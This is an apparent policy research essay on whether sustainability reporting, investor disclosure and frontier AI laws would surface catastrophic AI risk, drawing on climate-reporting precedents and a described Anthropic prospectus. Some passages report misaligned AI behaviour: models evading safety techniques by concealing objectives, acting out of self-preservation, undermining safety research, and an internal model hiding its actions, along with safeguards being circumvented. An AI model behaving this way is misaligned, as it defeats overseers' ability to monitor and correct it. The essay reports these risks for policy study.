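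The danger of false comfort is greatest when the developer leaves the risk out of its report. If the developer reports the risk, the auditor can add a paragraph drawing attention to the uncertainty. The IAASB gives the example of a climate plan that depends on assumptions about events that may never happen. If the report omits catastrophic risk, the auditor has no estimate to warn readers about. Readers see a clean conclusion and may assume that someone independent looked for the danger and found none.

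Assurance can discourage careless omissions even if the auditor tests very little. A sustainability team that expects questions about what it left out has a reason to speak to the company's safety researchers and record what they said, and managers who have to sign a statement about their assumptions have a reason to read them first. This effect depends on auditors knowing enough to ask about catastrophic risk. An auditor who treats a frontier developer as an ordinary software company will not raise the subject.

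Limited assurance seems worth having, because a company can easily overlook this risk and a few basic questions would often prevent that. It protects much less against a company that has studied the risk and prefers not to disclose it. Such a company can prepare a careful file, choose defensible assumptions and receive a clean conclusion. Readers would be less likely to misinterpret that conclusion if the company, when describing its materiality process, stated that it had considered catastrophic risk and explained why it had left it out. The auditor could then check the explanation against the file.

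## What reporting to investors already brings out

The first compulsory EU reports under the revised standards are more than a year away, but investors already get something similar. A company that sells shares to the public in the US has to describe the main risks to its business, and buyers can sue if it leaves out one that matters. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares, includes a warning about risks to the existence of humanity. This suggests that catastrophic AI risk can appear in a company's reports without an impact materiality requirement.

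### How investor law treats an unlikely disaster

The US Supreme Court set the basic test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company had told its shareholders before they voted on a sale. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A lower court had asked only whether an investor *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought that test was too easy to meet and would lead companies afraid of lawsuits to overwhelm shareholders with trivial information.

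That test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks while it was holding them, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude. A takeover is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, so even early talks could be material.

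This looks like the ESRS 1 test for potential harms, except that the Court measured magnitude against the company's own activities. A disaster that kills a million people and one that kills nobody have the same magnitude in this sense if each would bankrupt the company.

Outside the US, many companies report to investors under the ISSB's standards, which address tail risk more directly. A company must consider whether information about low-probability, high-impact outcomes might be material, alone or together with others. Altiorem's *Sustainability-related risks and opportunities and the disclosure of material information*, a summary of the board's guidance, notes that such information may be material particularly when a company adds its risks together. A developer might think an engineered epidemic, an attack on a power grid and an escaped model are each too unlikely to mention, but it would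 also have to consider the chance that at least one of them happens.

The ISSB also prohibits companies from ignoring information they already have, so a developer could not disregard its own test results. But its *IFRS S1* (2023) excludes any risk that could not reasonably be expected to affect the company's own prospects. The instruction to consider unlikely outcomes applies only to the risks that remain.

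### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages. Length alone is weak evidence, since companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

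According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic said its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also warned of losing control of more autonomous systems, which could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" because of misalignment, badly specified objectives or a tendency to preserve themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them.

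The most informative passage is about Anthropic's own research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". If a model used inside the company were misaligned, it could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

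One of the company's ways of checking its safeguards may get worse as its models improve, which weakens any claim that the safeguards keep the risk low. Readers of an impact report would want this kind of information.

Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic accident might cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. This fits Trout's estimate that insurers could cover roughly $20 billion at most. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic has made some uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses, and that insurance for its directors is becoming more expensive. Anthropic told investors that even an accident at a rival could hurt the company by setting off a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

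None of this deterred buyers. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. It raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports. Investors may have judged the danger small, or, because Anthropic had discussed it publicly for years, they may have decided long before that it was worth bearing.

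OpenAI has published no prospectus to compare with this one. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion when it filed confidentially in June 2026, which US rules allow while SEC staff review a draft. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready to sell shares in 2027. Until then, one of the largest frontier developers does not have to give the public a list of risk factors. The same is true of any developer that never sells shares to the public, whatever its models can do.

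### What the warnings leave out

None of the passages quoted above contains a probability, a possible number of deaths, or a level of danger at which Anthropic would withdraw a model. The SEC's rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky, but they don't require any of these three things, and a company can comply without giving any figures.

The wording is also distant for such a serious subject. The warning about humanity opens with concerns raised by people "both within our organization" and outside it, but Anthropic doesn't state whether the company shares them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. This criticism is fair to the opening of the warning but less fair to the passage on safety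 research, which is candid. Anthropic may have answered some of the criticism. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended filing in early November contained new text on AI safety.

A larger omission follows from the filing's purpose, which is to inform investors about risks to the company. In the passages Ortutay quotes, Anthropic moves from a danger to the public to a danger to itself, often in the same sentence. For example, it warns that if its models develop too fast for its safety measures, the result could "adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company counted AI's risks to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to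 cover that harm.

Chakravorti would build that statement partly on a register of 103 AI risks, drawn from investigations, court cases and press reports. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a doctor in Poland whose skills declined from relying on AI. These harms are real, and a prospectus is unlikely to reveal them. But a register of past harms cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened, so his proposal would need a separate way to address tail risk.

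Anthropic has one duty that resembles impact reporting. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such companies to report regularly to shareholders on how they have served their public purpose and the interests of the people they affect.

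This statement could be a natural place to disclose catastrophic risk, since it covers effects on other people for their own sake. But Delaware lets the board choose the standards for measuring progress, and the statement is addressed to shareholders. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results. A developer can also avoid the duty by incorporating as an ordinary company.

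### Why the warnings are long and general

Under US law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material fact missing from its registration statement, the filing that includes the prospectus. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they checked the contents properly. A lawyer therefore takes far less risk by including a danger than by leaving it out.

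Warnings can also protect a company against suits over its optimistic forecasts. In 1993 an appeals court dismissed a claim by people who had bought bonds in one of Donald Trump's casinos, because the prospectus had warned them in detail that the casino might not earn enough to repay its debts. Congress enacted a similar protection in 1995. It covers many statements companies make after they are listed, but not those made in an initial public offering, where companies still have to rely on the protection developed by the courts.

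Judges want warnings to be specific to the company, which probably explains why Anthropic wrote about its models doing its own research. They also object when a company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 an appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data this way. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have taken this into account, writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

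Reporting to investors is less likely to bring out numerical estimates of catastrophic risk, because they could be used against the developer in court. If a developer wrote that it put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, its investors' lawyers would respond to an accident by asking for every email in which an employee had suggested a higher figure. Writing only that a catastrophe "could" occur carries less legal risk, since the statement remains true whatever happens. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

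Since 2020, the SEC has required companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of no more than two pages, in an attempt to discourage excessive length. Anthropic's section is about six times the 15-page threshold, so the requirement is evidently not much of a deterrent.

Liability makes warnings to investors harder to dismiss as marketing than voluntary statements are. Before the filing, the website The State of AI observed that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", but officers and directors have to sign what goes to the SEC. Liability protects better against understatement than exaggeration, though, because an investor who makes money has little reason to sue over a warning that was too gloomy.

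Other companies face the same incentives when they write their annual reports. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was reputational damage, mentioned by 38%, while 20% mentioned cybersecurity. The index includes restaurant chains and makers of household goods as well as AI developers.

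Nearly three-quarters of large companies warn investors about AI, so a reader learns very little from the presence of a warning, though the companies may all be right to worry. A restaurant chain worried about an embarrassing chatbot and a developer whose model could help make a weapon both count as having disclosed an AI risk. To distinguish between them, a reader needs test results and some account of who could be harmed, and investor law does not specifically require either.

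### How much of the loss shareholders bear

Investors' interest in a catastrophe has a limit that one can write down. Let p be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, D the damage it would do, and E the value of the company's shares, known as its equity. If the company had to pay for all the damage, its shareholders would lose D or E, whichever is smaller:

- shareholders' expected loss = p × the smaller of D and E

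The earlier invented case had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a million deaths, valued at $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. How much of that harm falls on shareholders depends on what the company is worth.

| Value of the company | Shareholders' expected loss each year | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 million | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | 10% |
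| $1.5 trillion (Anthropic at its offer price) | $150 million | 15% |

The last row only shows what a company of Anthropic's size has at stake, and the chance is not an estimate for Anthropic. Shareholders of a company that size have 75 times as much to lose as those of the $20 billion company, so reporting to investors should work better for the largest developers than for small ones. If the accident killed 100,000 people instead of a million, the damage would be $1 trillion, and the owners of a $1.5 trillion company would in principle bear all of it.

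In practice the victims would get much less. Most of a developer's share price reflects expected future profits, and those expectations could vanish on the day of the accident. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion before the offering. Shareholders could lose more than a trillion dollars while the victims received far less.

To someone deciding whether to buy the shares, even the largest figure in the table is trivial. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $83 is worth less than one cent, and the share price moved by many dollars within hours on the first day of trading. Companies also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too much debt or a better competitor, far more often than once in 10,000 years. Under the test in *Basic*, a reasonable investor could ignore this danger.

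The formula leaves out some losses. A government might ban a developer's products after an accident that did fairly little damage (a small D), and shareholders could then lose everything. The result also changes if the danger is much more likely. At a 1% yearly chance, the owners of a $1.5 trillion company would have an expected loss of $15 billion a year, which a careful investor would want to know about.

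So the financial test can lead a company to disclose catastrophic AI risk when the company thinks the risk is fairly likely, or when its lawyers are cautious. An outsider cannot tell from the wording of Anthropic's warning which of these explains it. The test gives a company little reason to disclose a danger it believes is very unlikely.

### Investors who own a little of everything

One reply is that the formula counts the wrong investors. Pension funds and index funds own shares in thousands of companies. If one developer caused an epidemic, such a fund would lose money on airlines, hotels, banks and almost everything else it owned, so information about the developer's effects on the world would be financial information for the fund.

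Madison Condon, a legal scholar, made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A fund that owns the whole market may gain by pressing an oil company to cut its emissions, even at the expense of the company's profits, if the cut prevents larger losses elsewhere in the fund's portfolio.

The numbers for AI look promising at first. Suppose all other listed companies are worth $100 trillion, to take a round figure, and the catastrophe would reduce their value by 20%. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000:

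- expected loss on a developer worth $1 trillion: $100 million a year
- expected loss on all other companies: $20 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $2 billion a year

Shareholders as a whole would have 21 times as much reason to want the danger removed as they would if they considered only the developer's losses. They should want the developer to spend far more on safety than those losses alone would justify.

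But the expected loss is still small for each investor. Someone with $1 million spread across the whole market would lose about $208,000 in the catastrophe, for an expected loss of roughly $21 a year. Spreading investments widely gives more people a reason to care about the developer's conduct, but only a weak one. A very large fund might still act, because it manages money for millions of people and its total stake is large.

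The law is another obstacle. The ISSB limits its standards to risks that affect the reporting company's own prospects, so losses at airlines and hotels count only if they also affect the developer's prospects. US courts could in theory decide that a reasonable investor is diversified. But under *Basic*, they must consider an event's magnitude for the company, and a developer's lawyers could hardly be expected to estimate how an accident would affect every other share in the market.

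Diversified investors may also lack the power to use what they learn. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), Roberto Tallarita doubted that index funds would do much about climate change, partly because they bear only some of the damage and have limited influence over individual companies. Index funds have even less influence than usual over Anthropic, because the company's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and a trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. An index fund could object to a disclosure, but it could not outvote the founders on those matters, and it normally has to keep the shares as long as they are in the index.

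Such a fund might not ask for more caution, because it also owns the companies that expect to profit from better AI. If faster progress raised the value of the whole market by even 1%, the gain would be far larger than an expected loss of $2 billion a year. A purely financial investor might therefore ask the developer to move faster.

The most serious difficulty is that share prices are a poor measure of deaths. Most people in the world own no shares, and their deaths do not necessarily reduce dividends. The Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate. The S&P 500 fell by about a third in early 2020 but reached a new record by August and ended the year higher than it began, so an investor who owned the whole market would have seen little or no loss over the year. Government spending helped the recovery a great deal,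 and an engineered virus might do much more economic damage.

A risk of human extinction could leave a company's share price unchanged. Investors would have no use for money in a future where everyone dies, so that possibility gives them no financial reason to pay less for the shares today.

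## What reporting on climate transition risk shows

Climate reporting is the best-documented precedent for a duty to report catastrophic AI risk. Investors may have no financial reason to think about human extinction, but they have spent a decade asking companies about climate change, another uncertain, long-run danger. Since 2017, thousands of companies have tried to describe how climate change could affect them decades from now, and researchers have checked what these companies wrote and whether reporting changed what they did.

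### Risk to the company and harm to everyone else

Transition risk is the financial risk to a company from the move to a low-carbon economy, for example from a carbon tax or from customers switching to electric cars. It can differ from the company's impact on other people, which is its greenhouse gas emissions. A hotel beside an airport emits very little but could lose most of its guests if flying became expensive. A coal power station in a country that never taxes carbon may face little transition risk for decades, though it does a lot of damage.

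For many companies, impact on the climate is also financially material, because governments make emissions costly. A cement maker that emits 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has to pay €150 for each tonne owes €900 million. No government charges an AI developer for exposing the public to a small chance of disaster, so that impact doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

Reporting on climate transition risk is a limited precedent for AI because it shows how well companies describe risks they face themselves, which they have their own reasons to study. Evidence from emissions reporting is closer to the AI case because it concerns harm to others.

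### How companies came to report transition risk

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) because investors could not price climate risk without better information. In June 2017, the TCFD recommended that companies make 11 disclosures covering governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The most demanding was a description of how resilient the company's strategy would be under different climate scenarios, including one in which warming stays at 2°C or less.

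Nobody could give a reliable probability for a carbon price of €150 in 2035. Scenario analysis avoids the problem, because a company works out what would happen to it at that price without estimating how likely the price is. The TCFD published guidance on the method in 2020 for companies outside finance. In outline, a company takes four steps:

1. It chooses two or more pathways for the world, usually one with little new climate policy and one with rapid cuts in emissions. The International Energy Agency and a network of central banks publish pathways that anyone can use.
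2. It translates each pathway into prices and demand for its own products.
3. It tests how the business would perform under each, and whether a change of plan would help.
4. It discloses the result and the main assumptions.

Suppose a cement maker sells 10 million tonnes a year at a profit of €20 a tonne before any carbon price. Each tonne causes 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, and the company can pass 70% of any carbon cost on to its customers.

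| | Little new policy | Rapid cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price per tonne of carbon dioxide | €20 | €150 |
| Cement sold | 10 million tonnes | 9 million tonnes |
| Carbon cost per tonne of cement | €12 | €90 |
| Part the company absorbs (30%) | €3.60 | €27 |
| Profit per tonne of cement | €16.40 | −€7 |
| Profit per year | €164 million | −€63 million |

The company would lose money if governments acted quickly, so it tests a response. New kilns would halve its emissions and add €20 to the cost of each tonne of cement. If its competitors kept their old kilns, the market price would stay €63 higher, and the company would earn 20 + 63 − 45 − 20 = €18 a tonne, or €162 million a year. An investor could learn more from this analysis about what the company's future depends on than from a general statement about resilience.

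The ISSB built the TCFD's recommendations into its climate standard, IFRS S2, in June 2023, and the TCFD disbanded that October. The Financial Stability Board's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023) states that the ISSB's rules let companies report on climate alone in their first year. CDP's *Scaling the Standard 2026* (2026) reports that jurisdictions with about 60% of the world's GDP have decided to use the ISSB's standards or are taking steps to do so.

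IFRS S2 requires a company to use scenario analysis when it assesses its resilience, but does not specify which scenarios to use. S&P Global notes that, under the ISSB's 2026 guidance, companies must assess their resilience every year but do not have to update the scenario analysis as often.

ESRS E1, the EU's climate standard, also draws on the TCFD. Because the EU uses double materiality, ESRS E1 treats emissions as an impact as well as a source of financial risk. Under the revised version, a company that publishes a transition plan must explain itself if its targets are not compatible with the shared benchmark of limiting warming to 1.5°C, according to IBR-IRE.

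### Most companies skipped the difficult part

The TCFD's last progress report, the *2023 Status Report* (2023), reviewed 1,365 large companies. For 2020, only 4% disclosed how resilient their strategy was under different scenarios. That rose to 11% for 2022, still the lowest rate among the 11 disclosures the TCFD recommends. About 66% of the same companies disclosed their emissions that year.

A company can calculate much of its emissions from fuel and electricity bills, but to disclose its resilience, managers have to imagine how the business might fail and put that in writing. Of more than 200 companies that the TCFD surveyed, nearly 90% rated this disclosure somewhat or very difficult. The TCFD used AI software to search the reports for relevant passages, so the 11% is the share of companies that wrote something on the subject, whether or not it was useful.

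Technology and media companies disclosed the least of the eight industries in the review, an average of 3.7 of 11 items. This is probably weak evidence of how they would handle AI risk, because the TCFD considered them less exposed to climate change than most of the other industries.

The IFRS Foundation, the ISSB's parent organisation, took over the monitoring and reviewed a larger group of 3,814 companies for 2023. In its *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024), the share of companies disclosing resilience ranges from 22% in Europe to 4% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only 2–3% made all 11 disclosures. The sample included many smaller companies, which tend to disclose less, so these figures don't show that reporting got worse.

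Many of these companies were free to leave the information out. Australia has since made climate reporting compulsory under a standard based on IFRS S2, and Anthesis' *Early Insights into How Global Companies Are Interpreting ISSB Requirements in Practice* examined 15 of the first reports. Most disclosed their scenarios, but many did not explain how the scenarios affected their strategy. Fifteen reports are a small sample, and Anthesis, a consultancy that sells advice on reporting, has some interest in finding faults. Still, a legal duty seems to get companies to publish scenarios more easily than to use them.

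Investors with trillions of dollars were asking companies for information about climate transition risk, and it concerned the companies' own survival. AI developers would have less encouragement from investors to describe how their safeguards might fail, and doing so would embarrass them more. A general request for information about catastrophic risk is therefore likely to produce several paragraphs on board oversight and very little on what happens when a filter stops working.

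### Selective disclosure

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, trained a language model to recognise the kinds of information that the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) had asked for, then applied it to the reports of some 800 companies that had publicly supported the TCFD. Declaring support did little to increase disclosure. Companies also favoured the categories that revealed least about their exposure, and reported less often on strategy or targets. Bingler and colleagues argued that only mandatory reporting would solve the problem.

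In a later study of more than 14,000 annual reports, the same researchers measured how many of a company's climate commitments were too vague to check. Companies that made more of these vague commitments tended to have faster-growing emissions afterwards. The study cannot show that vague language causes emissions, but it suggests that readers should treat such language as a bad sign.

Companies have also used double materiality selectively. In *Reporting for change*, Panfilo, Scarpa and Canestraro examined reports for 2022 from 442 large listed European companies, before the CSRD applied to them. Ninety-two companies, or 21%, said they used double materiality. Two-thirds of those 92 did not disclose how they had assessed both impacts and financial risks. An earlier study of 76 companies, which Panfilo and colleagues cite, found almost the same proportion.

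Panfilo and colleagues then tested whether companies that had adopted double materiality managed environmental and social risks better. They used a commercial rating of each company's unmanaged risk, on which a lower score is better. Adopters scored 19.5 on average and non-adopters 19.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was similar when they controlled for size, profitability, country and industry, and when they looked at EU and non-EU companies separately.

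This is weak evidence against an impact reporting duty. The rating measures risks to the company's own value, so a company could have greatly reduced the harm it did to other people without improving its score. Only 31 companies had disclosed both assessments, and they had done so voluntarily and for a single year. Panfilo and colleagues suggest that it may have been too early to see an effect, or that the companies already managed these risks well. Still, the result does not support the idea that a materiality assessment by itself makes a company safer.

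### When reporting changed what companies did

Published emissions figures have a better record. Since 2013, Britain has required its listed companies to include greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with similar European ones that didn't have to report emissions. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins.

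All the companies in the comparison belonged to the EU's emissions trading system, which already published figures for individual sites. The new rule made companies add up their emissions and put the total in a document that their directors and shareholders read. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of disclosure.

Studies from the US give similar results. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that industrial sites cut emissions by 7.9% after a federal programme began publishing their figures. Managers seem to have compared their own sites with their competitors' and tried to catch up. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found that emission rates at power plants fell by 7% under the same programme, but that companies which also owned plants outside it shifted emissions to those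 plants.

Mining may be the closest case to AI, because the harm is to people. A 2010 US law required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Injuries fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, while output per worker fell by roughly 0.9%.

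These results are the best evidence that disclosure can reduce harm that costs the company little. The reports contained an important number that the company could change within a year and outsiders could compare with a competitor's. For example, a mine manager can see that injuries fell from ten to eight. But a frontier developer's count of catastrophes will be zero every year until one happens, so its managers cannot improve on it.

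A developer could instead report on events that might come before a catastrophe, including how many ways around its filters testers found, how long it took to close them, and how many times people tried to steal its models. Reducing these numbers would probably make a catastrophe less likely. But a company can also find fewer problems by looking less carefully, and it is much harder to lower reported carbon dioxide emissions that way.

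The power plant case also suggests that developers who had to report only on models they release could keep the riskiest work on models that only their own staff use. That would move some of the loss-of-control risk out of the report without reducing it.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently weakened climate reporting. The EU, for example, had required companies to estimate "anticipated financial effects", meaning how climate change and other sustainability matters would affect their future cash flows, assets and costs. The revised ESRS keep this requirement but phase it in. Companies may at first omit nearly all of this information, except certain climate disclosures, and they have even longer before they must give figures. According to IBR-IRE, they may also withhold estimates in exceptional cases if publishing them would seriously harm their commercial position.

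The EU kept requiring emissions figures but postponed the long-range estimates because many companies lacked the skills to produce good ones. The same objection would apply to a duty to publish a probability of catastrophe, and legislators under pressure to cut costs would probably postpone that duty too.

The revision also includes a rule that an estimate does not automatically count as an error if the company later changes it because of new information, as long as the estimate was reasonable and properly supported at the time. The rule concerns financial effects, but the reasoning applies at least as well to estimates of catastrophic AI risk. A developer might put a risk at 1 in 10,000 a year and raise it to 1 in 1,000 after testing a more capable model. Without similar protection, its lawyers would advise it not to publish anything it might have to correct.

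The protection should not cover a company that ignored evidence it had. The EU's wording would exclude such a company, because its estimate was never properly supported.

The US has pulled back much further from climate disclosure. In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required listed companies to report how material climate risks affected their strategy, business model and outlook, and what they had done about them, according to Harvard EELP's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026). The rule also covered greenhouse gas emissions and the cost of severe weather. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024. On 27 March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending the rule in court (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule*, 2026). The appeals court then paused the case until the SEC either changed the rule or defended it again.

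In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal its climate disclosure rule, calling it "a dramatic overreach" of its legal authority and bad policy. The public had until 3 August to comment (SBA Office of Advocacy, *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Public pension fund managers objected that the rule would provide valuable information they could not always get elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). The SEC does not appear to have completed the repeal by the autumn, but the rule has never taken effect.

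American companies still have to disclose some climate risks. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) points out that the SEC's 2010 guidance remains in place, so a company must report a climate risk that is material to investors under the ordinary disclosure rules. Roughly the same standard applies to catastrophic AI risk in the US today.

The dispute about authority is more discouraging for AI risk disclosure than the dispute about cost. The SEC's job is to protect investors, and it now believes that even requiring detailed reporting on climate risks to companies exceeds that role. A rule about harm to people who own no shares would be harder to defend on the same legal basis. The EU doesn't have this problem because the CSRD has covered impacts on society from the start.

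### A common unit

Climate reporting depends on the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, a single unit for measuring different greenhouse gases. A tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, so anyone can add up or compare two companies' emissions.

The revised ESRS allow three ways of deciding which sites' emissions belong to a company, and IBR-IRE warns that this may make reports harder to compare. Anyone can still see what a company is counting and ask it to explain its choice.

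Nobody can measure catastrophic AI risk in expected deaths per year, which would be the obvious unit, but researchers could agree on units for parts of the problem. One might be how much more often novices complete a difficult laboratory task with a model's help. If 5 in 100 succeed using only a search engine and 20 in 100 succeed with the model, the increase is 15 percentage points. Another might be the share of a standard set of attacks that gets past a developer's filters.

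Such measures would allow comparison between developers, and comparison seems to have driven the emissions cuts in Tomar's study. The measures could not be summed across developers the way tonnes of carbon dioxide can, because an attacker needs only one dangerous model.

Developers can measure the computing power they use to train a model, so some people might suggest it as the equivalent of carbon. It is a fair guide to how capable the model is likely to be, but it doesn't reflect safeguards such as filters. If a developer trained two identical models and put strict filters on only one, the computing power would be the same for both.

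### Shared scenarios

AI developers could adopt shared scenarios fairly easily. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel to consider slow and rapid progress separately. An independent body could publish a handful of more specific scenarios, and every frontier developer could test its safeguards against them. In one, a method for getting around a developer's filters might spread online. In another, someone might steal the model, and in a third, a model working inside the company might start hiding what it was doing.

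The cement maker asks whether its business would survive each pathway, but a developer reporting on impacts would have to ask whether the public would be safe. Take the earlier invented model, which has a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack without its filter and a 1 in 10,000 chance with it. Suppose a way around the filter appears once during the year and makes it useless until the developer fixes it:

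- fixed in one day: about a 1 in 7,900 chance for the year
- fixed in one month: about a 1 in 1,100 chance for the year

The absolute figures depend on guesses, but the comparison shows that how long a fix takes matters a great deal. A developer can measure that time, practise reducing it and report it without estimating how likely anyone is to find a way around the filter. This is probably the most useful lesson from climate reporting.

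AI developers should not choose their own scenarios. IFRS S2 lets each company choose its climate scenarios, and a developer with the same freedom could pick only the failures it was ready for. If an independent body chose the scenarios instead, it would have to be careful about how much it published, since a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker.

AI scenarios would also go out of date faster than climate scenarios. A cement maker can reasonably use the same carbon price pathways for two or three years, because kilns last for decades and climate policy usually moves slowly. In that time, AI models may go from only answering questions to being able to run a laboratory's equipment, and a scenario written for the earlier models would be no use for the later ones.

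### A measured cause

Scientists can trace how burning fuel causes warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The cement maker's 6 million tonnes a year therefore add about three millionths of a degree. This contribution is tiny, but the company cannot dispute it by citing a more optimistic expert. Researchers can also check their predictions against temperature records, because warming is already happening.

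AI has nothing like this for catastrophes and could develop only part of it. Experiments can measure how much a model helps a novice and how often a filter fails, but they cannot safely establish how often a system that escapes its operators' control would go on to kill people. A long record of smaller accidents might help, but linking those accidents to catastrophes would still require judgement.

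Climate change has tail risks too, such as the collapse of a major ice sheet or warming far beyond the central forecasts. These resemble an AI catastrophe more closely than a carbon tax does, but climate reporting barely covers them. No one expects a cement maker to estimate how much it adds to the chance that an ice sheet collapses. Readers don't need that estimate because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to both ordinary warming and the risk of the extreme cases. A company that reports and cuts its emissions therefore reduces its contribution to both.

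An AI developer has no equivalent single figure. Its filters might block nearly all everyday scams and crude threats but still fail against one skilled attacker who has spent months preparing. A report that counted only everyday misuse could show steady improvement while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

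## What AI safety laws already make developers publish

Some governments have disclosure laws specifically about AI catastrophes. These laws require frontier developers to publish how they assess and control catastrophic risks, whether or not those risks would interest investors or pass a sustainability materiality test. If the laws work well, sustainability reports may add little to what developers already disclose.

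California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

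### Who publishes what

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning one whose training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Both figures are in the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. The state amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

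The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

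| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; risk summaries with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Regulator only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
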